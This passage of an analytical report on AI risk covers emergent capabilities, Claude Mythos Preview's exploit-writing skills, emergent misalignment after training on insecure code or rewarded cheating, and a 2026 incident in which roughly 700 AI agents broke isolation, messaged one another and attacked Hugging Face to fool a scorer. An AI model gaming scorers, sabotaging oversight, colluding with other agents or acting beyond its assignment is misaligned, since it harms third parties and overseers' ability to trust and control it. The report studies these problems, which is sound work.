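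A later survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), reports that the merged model was a top performer at Japanese maths, a capability "present in neither parent model individually". The gain was useful and required no new training. But the developers were looking for this ability, and a maths model working with a translation program could have solved the same problems, so the ability is emergent only in a very loose sense. The experiment still shows that people who could not afford to train a large model can combine the abilities of existing ones, which makes it harder to establish legally who developed the resulting model.

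### Dangerous combinations

Transfer seems most likely to be positive when the model already knows something about a subject from pre-training and the subjects require similar reasoning, as maths, coding and science do. Performance on specialized puzzles and games with unusual images is more likely to suffer. Most of the reinforcement learning experiments used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than Xiaomi's trillion-parameter model. Since Aghajanyan and colleagues found less competition in larger models, interference may be weaker in today's leading systems than in these experiments.

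The measured gain over a team of specialists is small, but small gains can matter in long tasks. If a model gets each step of a 20-step job right 95% of the time, it will finish about 36% of attempts, and at 97% it will finish about 54%. A hacking agent needs many steps to go right in a row, so a two-point gain that looks trivial on an ordinary test could make it considerably more dangerous.

None of these experiments tested that, because they measured school and competition maths, programming exercises, science questions, puzzles, games, robot control and office tools. A direct test would train one model on programming, one on computer networks and one on long independent projects, then train a fourth on all three. Researchers would then check whether the fourth model was better at breaking into a test network than the three specialists working together. Claude Mythos Preview's security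 skills, which came from other kinds of training, are the best-known example of the danger Yang describes. But nobody can say how much of its skill came from the combination without specialist models to compare it with.

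## Can dangerous capabilities be foreseen?

Developers can forecast a planned language model's overall loss quite accurately by training a series of smaller models, measuring how the loss falls as training compute rises, and extending the curve. But *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) reports that particular abilities can appear abruptly even while the overall loss falls smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. If every small model scores zero on a test, extending the line of scores predicts more zeros, so a developer who relied on that line could train a dangerous model without expecting it.

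### Sudden jumps and strict scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a test asks for the sum of two long numbers and gives no credit unless every digit is right. As models grow, they may get more and more digits right but still score zero, then suddenly seem to learn addition. Counting the correct digits would show steady progress. As in the pᵏ calculation, small gains at each step compound into a large gain on the whole task.

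However, some jumps in capability seem to be real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. A jump can therefore come from the model itself, although the jumps in large commercial models may have other causes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that finer scoring smooths out some jumps but not all. For example, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starts, only some copies may learn a skill.

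A regulator could accept Schaeffer's argument and still care most about the all-or-nothing score, because an attacker who completes 31 of the 32 steps needed to take over a network has not taken it over. A smoother score is useful as an early warning only if it tracks the all-or-nothing score, and it may not. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven weak models by a smooth measure, the probability each assigned to correct worked solutions, and compared this with their true ranking by the share of problems they solved. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, agreement was 0.33 on competition maths and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. This was a difficult case, because the models' true scores were all within about one percentage point of each other.

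The number of attempts matters too, since a criminal can run a model many times and needs only one success. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked models by average success and by the chance of at least one success in 50 tries. The two rankings were the same on competition maths but showed almost no agreement on Humanity's Last Exam. A regulator who wants to limit hacking ability therefore has to specify how many tries a model gets.

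### Forecasts from smaller models

Researchers still disagree about how well they can forecast test scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) argues that forecasts fail when an ability emerges, because small models follow a different curve from large ones. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular tests rises predictably with the training budget. A month later, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) states that predicting such scores reliably "remains a challenge".

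In November 2026 van Adrichem and colleagues described a way to get useful scores from models that are too weak for a test. They give the model part of a worked solution, and vary how much it sees. Models that score close to zero without help start to get some answers right, and their accuracy rises smoothly as the hint grows. The researchers then fit one formula to all the results:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

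C is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute, and H is the size of the hint. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, A and B set its upper and lower limits, and F is the score of a model that is too weak to make progress. The researchers estimate the β values from the data. To forecast a large model's score on the real test, they put in its compute and set H to zero.

The formula treats help and compute as interchangeable. Suppose β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 6. Showing a model a third of the solution then adds 2 to the sum inside the brackets, and so does training it with ten times the compute. If a small model gets 25% of the problems right when shown a third of each solution, the forecast for a model trained with ten times the compute and given no hints is also 25%.

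Van Adrichem and colleagues predicted how a model trained with 10²³ FLOP would score on school maths problems, based only on small models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP. They gave the small models hints, which in this test came from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced the small model's choice of words. The prediction was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%, while an ordinary forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across five model families and three tests, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

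This large improvement weakens the claim that nobody can predict an ability that small models lack. But the method needs a verified worked solution to every problem, and van Adrichem and colleagues have not tried it on safety tests or on long tasks that an AI agent does alone. It also works best with several models of each size. With only one model of each size, the average error in the school maths forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

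Later stages of training add uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar training compute can perform very differently after fine-tuning and other later training. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. A forecast that is right about the pre-trained model could therefore be wrong about the one customers use. Forecasting a score also requires choosing a test first, so the method offers little protection against dangers nobody has thought of.

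### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's own explanation, that the model was not explicitly trained to hack and its hacking skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." Such skills are emergent in the loosest sense, but they may still have been predictable. Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic trained the model for them, because the company keeps its mix of training data private.

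Mythos Preview was far better at exploiting software flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model. In March, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In several hundred attempts to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on the same kind of task. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that nearly all the successful runs relied on the same two flaws, and that the test left out some of the browser's normal protections. Mythos Preview still did much better than the older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test.

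Another of Anthropic's tests shows how much the choice of score matters. Anthropic ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash they caused in each from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest grades, and the newer Mythos Preview caused 595, a little more than twice as many. Mythos Preview also reached grade 5 ten times, which Opus 4.6 never did. The lower grades show that Opus 4.6 could already do part of the work, though the grade 5 results alone would make the ability seem to appear suddenly.

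The AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pattern in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, about 38% more than the next best model, Opus 4.6, which completed 16. But Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. On separate expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time.

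The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no human defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. AISI concludes that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has access, but AISI cannot say whether it could attack a well-defended one.

### Trends that changed within months

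AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, this was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports. The revision raises the expected growth over a year from about 2.8 times to about 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the faster trend predicted. AISI does not know whether they are exceptions or the beginning of a new trend.

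AISI also could not measure exactly how far ahead Mythos Preview was, because it had only six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, and the model completed all six every time. The model did this even though AISI had limited how much text each model could process per task, which makes results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do. AISI warns that its results do not show when AI will reach any particular level of ability.

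### How surprising the jump was

It makes sense that Mythos Preview developed strong hacking skills, because hacking overlaps heavily with programming. The improvements that made the model better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. Anthropic also saw signs during training that the model would be very capable in general. It was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use an early version widely. A careful forecaster could have expected the model to be better at hacking, but would probably have been wrong about how much better and how soon.

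*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index to estimate how surprising Mythos Preview's skills were. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from three to 13 months. A government that had expected this level of skill in November would have faced it in April. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some people who thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 had looked at results from an earlier version, which was close to GPT-5.5.

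Progress in software engineering as a whole seems to have stayed closer to its trend. AISI calculated from METR's data that the length of software task that models can complete had been doubling every 4.2 months, and including Mythos Preview only reduced this to 4 months. But adding one model has a limited effect on a fitted trend. Anthropic's index of hundreds of varied tests suggests a bigger change in general ability. On that index, the company's progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where it placed the start of that period. Few of the tests were hard enough for the model, so its score is very uncertain. The model fairly clearly beat expectations in cybersecurity, but whether it did so mainly there is less clear.

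Epoch AI also separates two skills that the debate often confused. Mythos Preview was clearly a big advance in writing exploits, but it is uncertain how much better it was than earlier models at finding flaws. Across 21 organizations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so many of these searches may have succeeded because people were searching harder. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than those tools at finding problems.

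The biggest surprise was in the work that depends most on combining several steps. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the model's ability to combine steps concerned Anthropic most in its own testing. The model could take a flaw, develop the pieces of an attack and combine them into a complete one. Tests of the separate pieces would have given some warning but understated the danger.

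### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

Another approach is to measure a model's abilities once it exists, then predict how it will do on tasks it has not tried. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question on 18 scales of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding what other people believe. A language model follows written rules to assign the ratings, which run from 0 to 5 or more. The model being studied then answers ADeLe, a set of 16,108 rated questions. The model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right.

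A model whose reasoning ability is 2 will probably fail a task that demands level 4 reasoning, however much it knows. To predict more precisely, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program that uses the ratings to estimate a model's chance of answering each question correctly. They tested it on 15 models. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

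The program did nearly as well on types of task it had not seen, at 81%, but fell to 75% on entire collections of questions it had not seen. The 75% figure is the better guide to how it would do on something really new. Its accuracy dropped most for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is that the questions cover too few combinations of demands and too few are hard enough for the best models. Still, 75% is useful for deciding which tasks to give a model, and the estimated chances of success were on average close to the actual success rates.

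This method is seriously limited for dangerous capabilities because ADeLe contains few tasks in which a model has to act, see what happens and change its plan, as a hacker does. Developers also need a model they can already run, so the method can help them decide what to test next, but they cannot use it to foresee dangers before training begins. Like a forecast from smaller models, it covers only tasks that somebody has thought to describe.

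### What this means for testing

Developers can often forecast a model's general level of ability, and sometimes its score on a particular test. They are much worse at predicting when it will become dangerous in one field. Before training, they should use small models to forecast programming and reasoning skills as well as hacking, and prepare to test for hacking if any of these is likely to improve sharply. Anthropic's example shows why developers should not test only for skills on the list of training tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that hints could also work for long tasks, by letting a weak model take over partway through a successful attempt. If the model could finish an attack from step 20 but not from step 1, developers would get an early warning that an ordinary test would not provide.

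Developers also need to repeat the tests during training, because a forecast made at the start may be off by months. Results can differ considerably between versions of a model, as they did for Mythos Preview. A newer version finished AISI's 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the version AISI had tested before. It also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never completed it.

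Ten attempts may not reveal what a model can do. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all ten about 35% of the time, and an attacker could keep trying. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at AISI's simulation costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so ten attempts cost $30,000 to $50,000 for each version. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford to repeat this many times during training, but many outside researchers cannot.

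Testing has to continue after release. In AISI's simulation, models got further when they could process more text, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the highest limit AISI tried. The same model could therefore fail a hacking test one year and pass it the next because computing had become cheaper and its users could afford to let it work longer.

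## Do bad habits learned on one task spread to others?

In 2025, researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, emergent in the sense that nobody had trained the model to give those answers. If a model that does many jobs can pick up a bad habit on one and carry it to the rest, that is a reason to worry about training one model on many tasks, even when it gains no new ability. Tests of a model's abilities may not detect this kind of change in its tendencies.

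### How a habit could travel

Because tasks share parameters, training that makes one kind of answer more likely can make others more likely too. For example, a simple model might have one adjustable number, a, that affects only its answers about code, and another, b, that affects all its answers. Its tendency to write insecure code depends on a + b, and its tendency to give harmful advice depends on b alone. Raising either tendency by 1 multiplies the odds of that behavior by about 2.7.

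A developer now trains the model on insecure code until a + b has risen by 6. Both numbers influence the code equally, so training raises each by 3. This raises the odds of harmful advice about 20-fold, for example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, although the training data contained no advice. Raising a by 6 and leaving b alone would have produced the same code, but nothing in the data favors that solution.

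In a real model, b could be something like a general willingness to harm the user. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models learned to misbehave in general more easily than in only one subject. The toy model also suggests that developers could remedy this by adding ordinary, harmless advice to the data. Training then pushes b back down, and a makes up the difference.

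### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues (2025, later published in *Nature*) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments from that study. In one, the model learned from secure answers to the same requests. In the other, it learned from the same insecure code, but the user had a legitimate reason to request it, such as a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Since the second control used identical code, the flaws alone cannot explain the broad misalignment. It seems to matter whether the examples show an assistant harming its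 user.

The often quoted 20% rate of harmful answers comes from eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had chosen in advance. The lower figure is a fairer estimate of how often the model misbehaved.

Schreiber and Goldstein got the same effect in GPT-4o but not in most other models. They trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, then asked them to complete sentences, including one about what they would do to someone who had betrayed them. DeepSeek-V3.1 said it would "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Only this model and one other, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training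 runs. In most of the affected runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before its behavior elsewhere got worse, so stopping early would have avoided the problem. This finding is more useful to developers who are already looking for misalignment than to those who don't know their data is bad.

Smaller models can also become broadly misaligned, because the effect depends partly on the training data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, mention experiments in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. In their own experiments at OpenAI, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and more so than insecure code did. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested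 robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct answers in the same subjects did not make the model misaligned.

Bad habits also spread when researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. The model received only a score, so it was not copying text that another model had written while pretending to be malicious.

Some of the findings are fragile, however. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to correct the model and protect it from the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the protection disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. They did reproduce the original effect, so their result casts more doubt on quick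 fixes than on the effect itself.

### When a model learns to cheat

No company would deliberately train its main model on insecure code, but companies do reward cheating by accident, as Xiaomi did when its model looked up published repairs. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this more realistic case. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or by training it on invented articles and blog posts about them. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks where the cheats worked, which Anthropic also used for its real models.

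After learning to cheat, the model misbehaved on all the researchers' tests of other behavior. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged work. Three remedies helped: preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training based on human feedback, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is allowed. In the toy model's terms, the permission explains the cheating, so training is less likely to raise b.

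Anthropic has since written that small changes to its normal training have not readily produced coherent or subtle misalignment. It has limited confidence in this finding because the study used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview.

Outside researchers have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at AISI with four open models. In the version with invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Averaged over six tests, the smaller Olmo model then misbehaved in 12.8% of cases in one run and 10.0% in another. Most of this came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which it did 65% of the time in the first run and 39% in the second. On the other tests, the rate never exceeded 10%.

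The invented documents may cause some of the misbehavior. Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone increased misbehavior in two of the four models, before any reinforcement learning, although Anthropic had not seen this. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also reports more misbehavior after training on such documents. But it found that cheating increased misalignment even when the researchers described the cheats only in the model's instructions, and that inoculation prompting and cheat-proof tasks reduced the increase.

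In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (July 2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding tasks with many different loopholes, without using invented documents. Both models learned to cheat frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Yet they showed almost no new misbehavior on Anthropic's six tests. When the researchers tried to provoke wider misbehavior by telling the model during training that cheating was evil, it still cheated but did not become worse in other ways. The models are not immune to misalignment, since both became misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples.

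One possible explanation is that a model trained on a few simple cheats learns a general tendency to cheat, while a model trained on many different ones learns only the specific tricks. Variety would then help prevent bad habits from spreading. Yudelson and Ivanov doubt this, since Anthropic's tasks were probably at least as varied as theirs, and they acknowledge that they may not have trained for long enough. One commenter on their post said that several earlier attempts to produce broad misalignment this way had failed and gone unpublished. If that is true, the published studies overstate how often it happens.

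There is better evidence that cheating spreads to other scored tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models that learned to cheat on a simple number puzzle also cheated on two sets of ordinary programming problems, though less often on the harder set. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), training a model to have a good character beforehand does not prevent it from cheating once reinforcement learning rewards cheating. The OpenAI researchers found that a model trained to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, although it scored zero on their main test of misalignment.

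### The learned-character explanation

The leading explanation is that pre-training taught the model to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Insecure code is more likely to come from a malicious character than from a helpful one, so fine-tuning on it can reduce the loss by strengthening the malicious character. The model then answers questions on every subject in that character.

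Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into patterns, called features, that people can often interpret. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active after training on bad data, then raised or lowered each one while the model answered questions. The feature that had the strongest effect is normally active when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. Raising this "toxic persona" feature made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and lowering it made the misaligned versions behave better. Some reasoning models also wrote in their working that they were playing a "bad boy" or a similar character.

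*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Raising a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting the features in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found stories about villains and domination.

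These experiments are good evidence that the features can cause and suppress misbehavior, but they don't prove that a single evil character causes all of it. Several of the strongest features in GPT-4o were related to sarcasm, and each kind of bad data produced a different pattern of misbehavior that no single feature matched. Rao and colleagues tracked another internal sign of misalignment, a sudden turn in the direction of the parameter changes, and found that it did not consistently coincide with bad behavior.

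A rival explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model forget its safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since the models that behaved best at the start worsened the most. But a version of GPT-4o that never had safety training became just as misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice. Forgetting also doesn't explain why fine-tuning on secure code does so little damage.

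Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with the pre-trained models they came from, question by question. If fine-tuning only uncovered habits the pre-trained models already had, the two should misbehave on the same questions. The correlation between their misbehavior was only about 0.3, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the reason for the spread as contested. For a regulator, the cause matters less than the fact that bad training data can affect a model's behavior far outside the data's subject.

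### Adding other tasks to the mix

In each of these studies, researchers took a model that was already broad and trained it on bad examples or badly scored tasks, so the studies do not show that adding tasks creates a fault. The model's breadth allowed the fault to spread to other tasks, and its broad training may also have given it examples of villains to imitate. To test whether multi-task training itself causes the fault, researchers would have to keep the bad examples the same and vary the number of other tasks. No published study is known to have done this.

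In closely related work, the OpenAI researchers mixed good and bad data, keeping the training set at 6,000 examples and changing the share that was bad. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code the bad share had to reach 75%. The toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad data, when ordinary tests still found no misalignment.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to answer in a template that looked like code, the rate rose to 25.0%. It was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

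They got a similar result when they trained GPT-4o on harmless recipes mixed with fish recipes that contained poison. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the model behaved well if a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time if the user was bored on a fishing trip. The toy model can explain this, because the harmless data holds down b, which affects everything, while a preserves the bad habit on questions that resemble the bad examples.

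Harmless tasks therefore weaken the effect considerably but can also hide what remains. A company that trains a model on many subjects, with one bad dataset among them, could end up with a model that passes general tests and misbehaves only in situations that resemble that dataset. Other remedies can also leave misbehavior that appears only in certain situations. After 10,000 further examples of good behavior, the model trained on insecure code still misbehaved in the code template, though only 0.41% of the time. Inoculation prompting also left triggers, including harmless instructions such as telling the model to be truthful. Even in the original control, which used insecure code written for a class, the trained GPT-4.1 misbehaved 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned a class.

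The kind of task seems to matter as well as the number of tasks. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four jobs (advising, tutoring, criticizing and summarizing). They trained models on bad examples from one combination and tested them on all twelve. Misalignment spread more readily to the same job in another subject than to another job in the same subject. For example, a model that learned to tutor badly in medicine would be more likely to tutor badly in finance than to write bad medical summaries. In a separate experiment with a small model and artificial data, habits spread further from tasks the model had already learned well. If this also holds for large models, the most capable ones may be more prone to spreading bad habits across tasks.

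Askin and colleagues also found that a misaligned teacher can pass its habits to a student through distillation, even if the student writes all the answers and the teacher only scores them. Training skills separately and joining them later, as NVIDIA does, might therefore not keep a bad habit out of the combined model, although the teacher and student in these experiments had started as the same model. Retraining on good examples from almost any of the twelve combinations brought misalignment close to zero, at least on the researchers' tests.

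### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face looks like a case of cheating that spread beyond its task. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of large numbers of AI agents and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assignment.

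The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. They wrongly assumed that the scorer would read the record of their work to check how they had reached each answer. This behavior fits a model that has learned to pursue a score by any available means better than it fits a generally malicious one.

But a single incident isn't enough to establish that training caused the behavior. The agents may have cheated partly because their tasks were impossible. They also influenced one another once they could communicate, so the 700 attackers can't be counted as independent pieces of evidence. The investigators concentrated on one week in July and did not cover earlier incidents during training. They relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the records. They also had no comparison model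 that was identical except that it had never been rewarded for cheating.

METR, where Wijk and Cotra work, has since called for independent investigations into what causes such incidents, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The most convincing check would be to retrain the model without the suspected tasks and repeat the evaluation in a properly isolated environment. If the new agents still tried to fool the scorer as often, those tasks were probably not the main cause.

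## Would narrow models or filtered training data avoid the danger?

A developer that cannot predict how a model's abilities will combine could try leaving some of them out. It could build a model that does only one job, or build a broad model and remove a dangerous subject from its training data.

### What narrow models can replace

Filtering training data requires a program that can read an enormous amount of text and pick out the parts to remove, and either a general or a narrow model can do this. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared programs for recognizing medical text, scoring each from 0 to 1 with penalties for both missed medical words and false alarms. An off-the-shelf language model with 395 million parameters scored 0.81, while a pair of small networks that they trained for the task, with 122 million parameters in total, scored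 0.88.

Anthropic had a similar experience when it tried to filter out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of finding such text. On invented test documents, the large general model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the job scored 0.94. On real training data, the small model worked well as a filter by itself, but adding Sonnet as a second step made the filter useless. Sonnet would also have cost too much to run on all the training data.

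These narrow models did well because someone had already defined the job and could score the answers. But Rathi and Radford used general models, including Claude Sonnet 4, to label the training examples for their small networks. A ban on general models could therefore make good narrow ones harder to build.

In science, narrow and general-purpose models often do different parts of the same project. DeepMind's AlphaProteo, for example, designs new proteins. Such designs often fail in the laboratory, but Bengio and colleagues report that testing them is still much faster than designing proteins by hand. Research groups have built AI agents that help with the other parts of a project, which include reading earlier research, choosing a problem, planning experiments and interpreting the results. General-purpose agents can now also operate the specialized tools themselves.

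Narrow models are poor substitutes for a broad one when part of the work is finding out what needs to be done. A programmer repairing unfamiliar software may need to interpret a customer's complaint, search the documentation and work out an old file format before changing any code. A collection of narrow tools could do this only if something chose between them, and choosing well takes broad ability. These examples don't show how much valuable work requires a broad model, which a government would want to know before restricting broad models.

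### Dangerous narrow models

The drug-discovery system that Anderljung and colleagues mention shows that a narrow model can be a hazard too. It normally proposed potential medicines and penalized any that seemed likely to be toxic. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues reversed the penalty so that the scoring rewarded toxicity. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the system took less than six hours to produce a list of molecules, including new ones that it predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons.

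The experiment shows how easily someone could redirect the system, but not whether its suggestions would work, because nobody made the molecules. A limit on the number of tasks still would not have helped, because a program has to predict toxicity to design safe drugs, and someone can use the same predictions to look for poisons.

Biology has the same problem. A model that designs antibodies to bind to a flu virus could also help someone make a virus bind better to the cells it infects, as *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* points out. Researchers have already used a biological model to design a heavily modified virus, although it infects bacteria, not people. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing biological tools. Of those 23%, 61.5% were fully open source, or about one in seven of all the best-performing tools.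 Another study found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards, whereas the makers of the big general models at least train them to refuse harmful requests.

Developers of biological models could leave data about pathogens out of training, give access only to selected researchers, train the models to refuse questions about dangerous viruses, or mark the designs so that others can trace them. DeepMind already restricts access to AlphaProteo. But many of these safeguards lack thorough testing, and users who download an open model can remove some of them. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen orders, which would help whether a design came from a narrow model, a general one or a person. Biological models also help scientists develop treatments and predict how pathogens will behave, which makes regulating them difficult for governments.

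### Removing a subject from the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a broad model could do without one dangerous subject. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and removed certain biology texts from the data for some of them. For safety, they used fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in for what a weapon maker would want to know.

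Their filter looked for about 6,000 suspicious terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the research group that helped run the project. The strict version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a short final stage. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck the suspicious documents in the final stage, and removed only 5.0% of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

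It was hard to measure what the filtered models had failed to learn, because a model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test just by picking the longest answer, while random guessing would give 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

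The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of it, in up to 10,000 training steps. The models still resisted relearning it, whereas earlier defenses had failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of a forbidden subject. It wore off quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

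The attack took 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who could run it could probably run a longer one. They think good training data would be harder to get. The biology texts they used came from a set of research datasets and tests that had cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. Users cannot reactivate an ability that a model never learned, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues, but they can still teach it, so filtering makes misuse harder without ruling it out.

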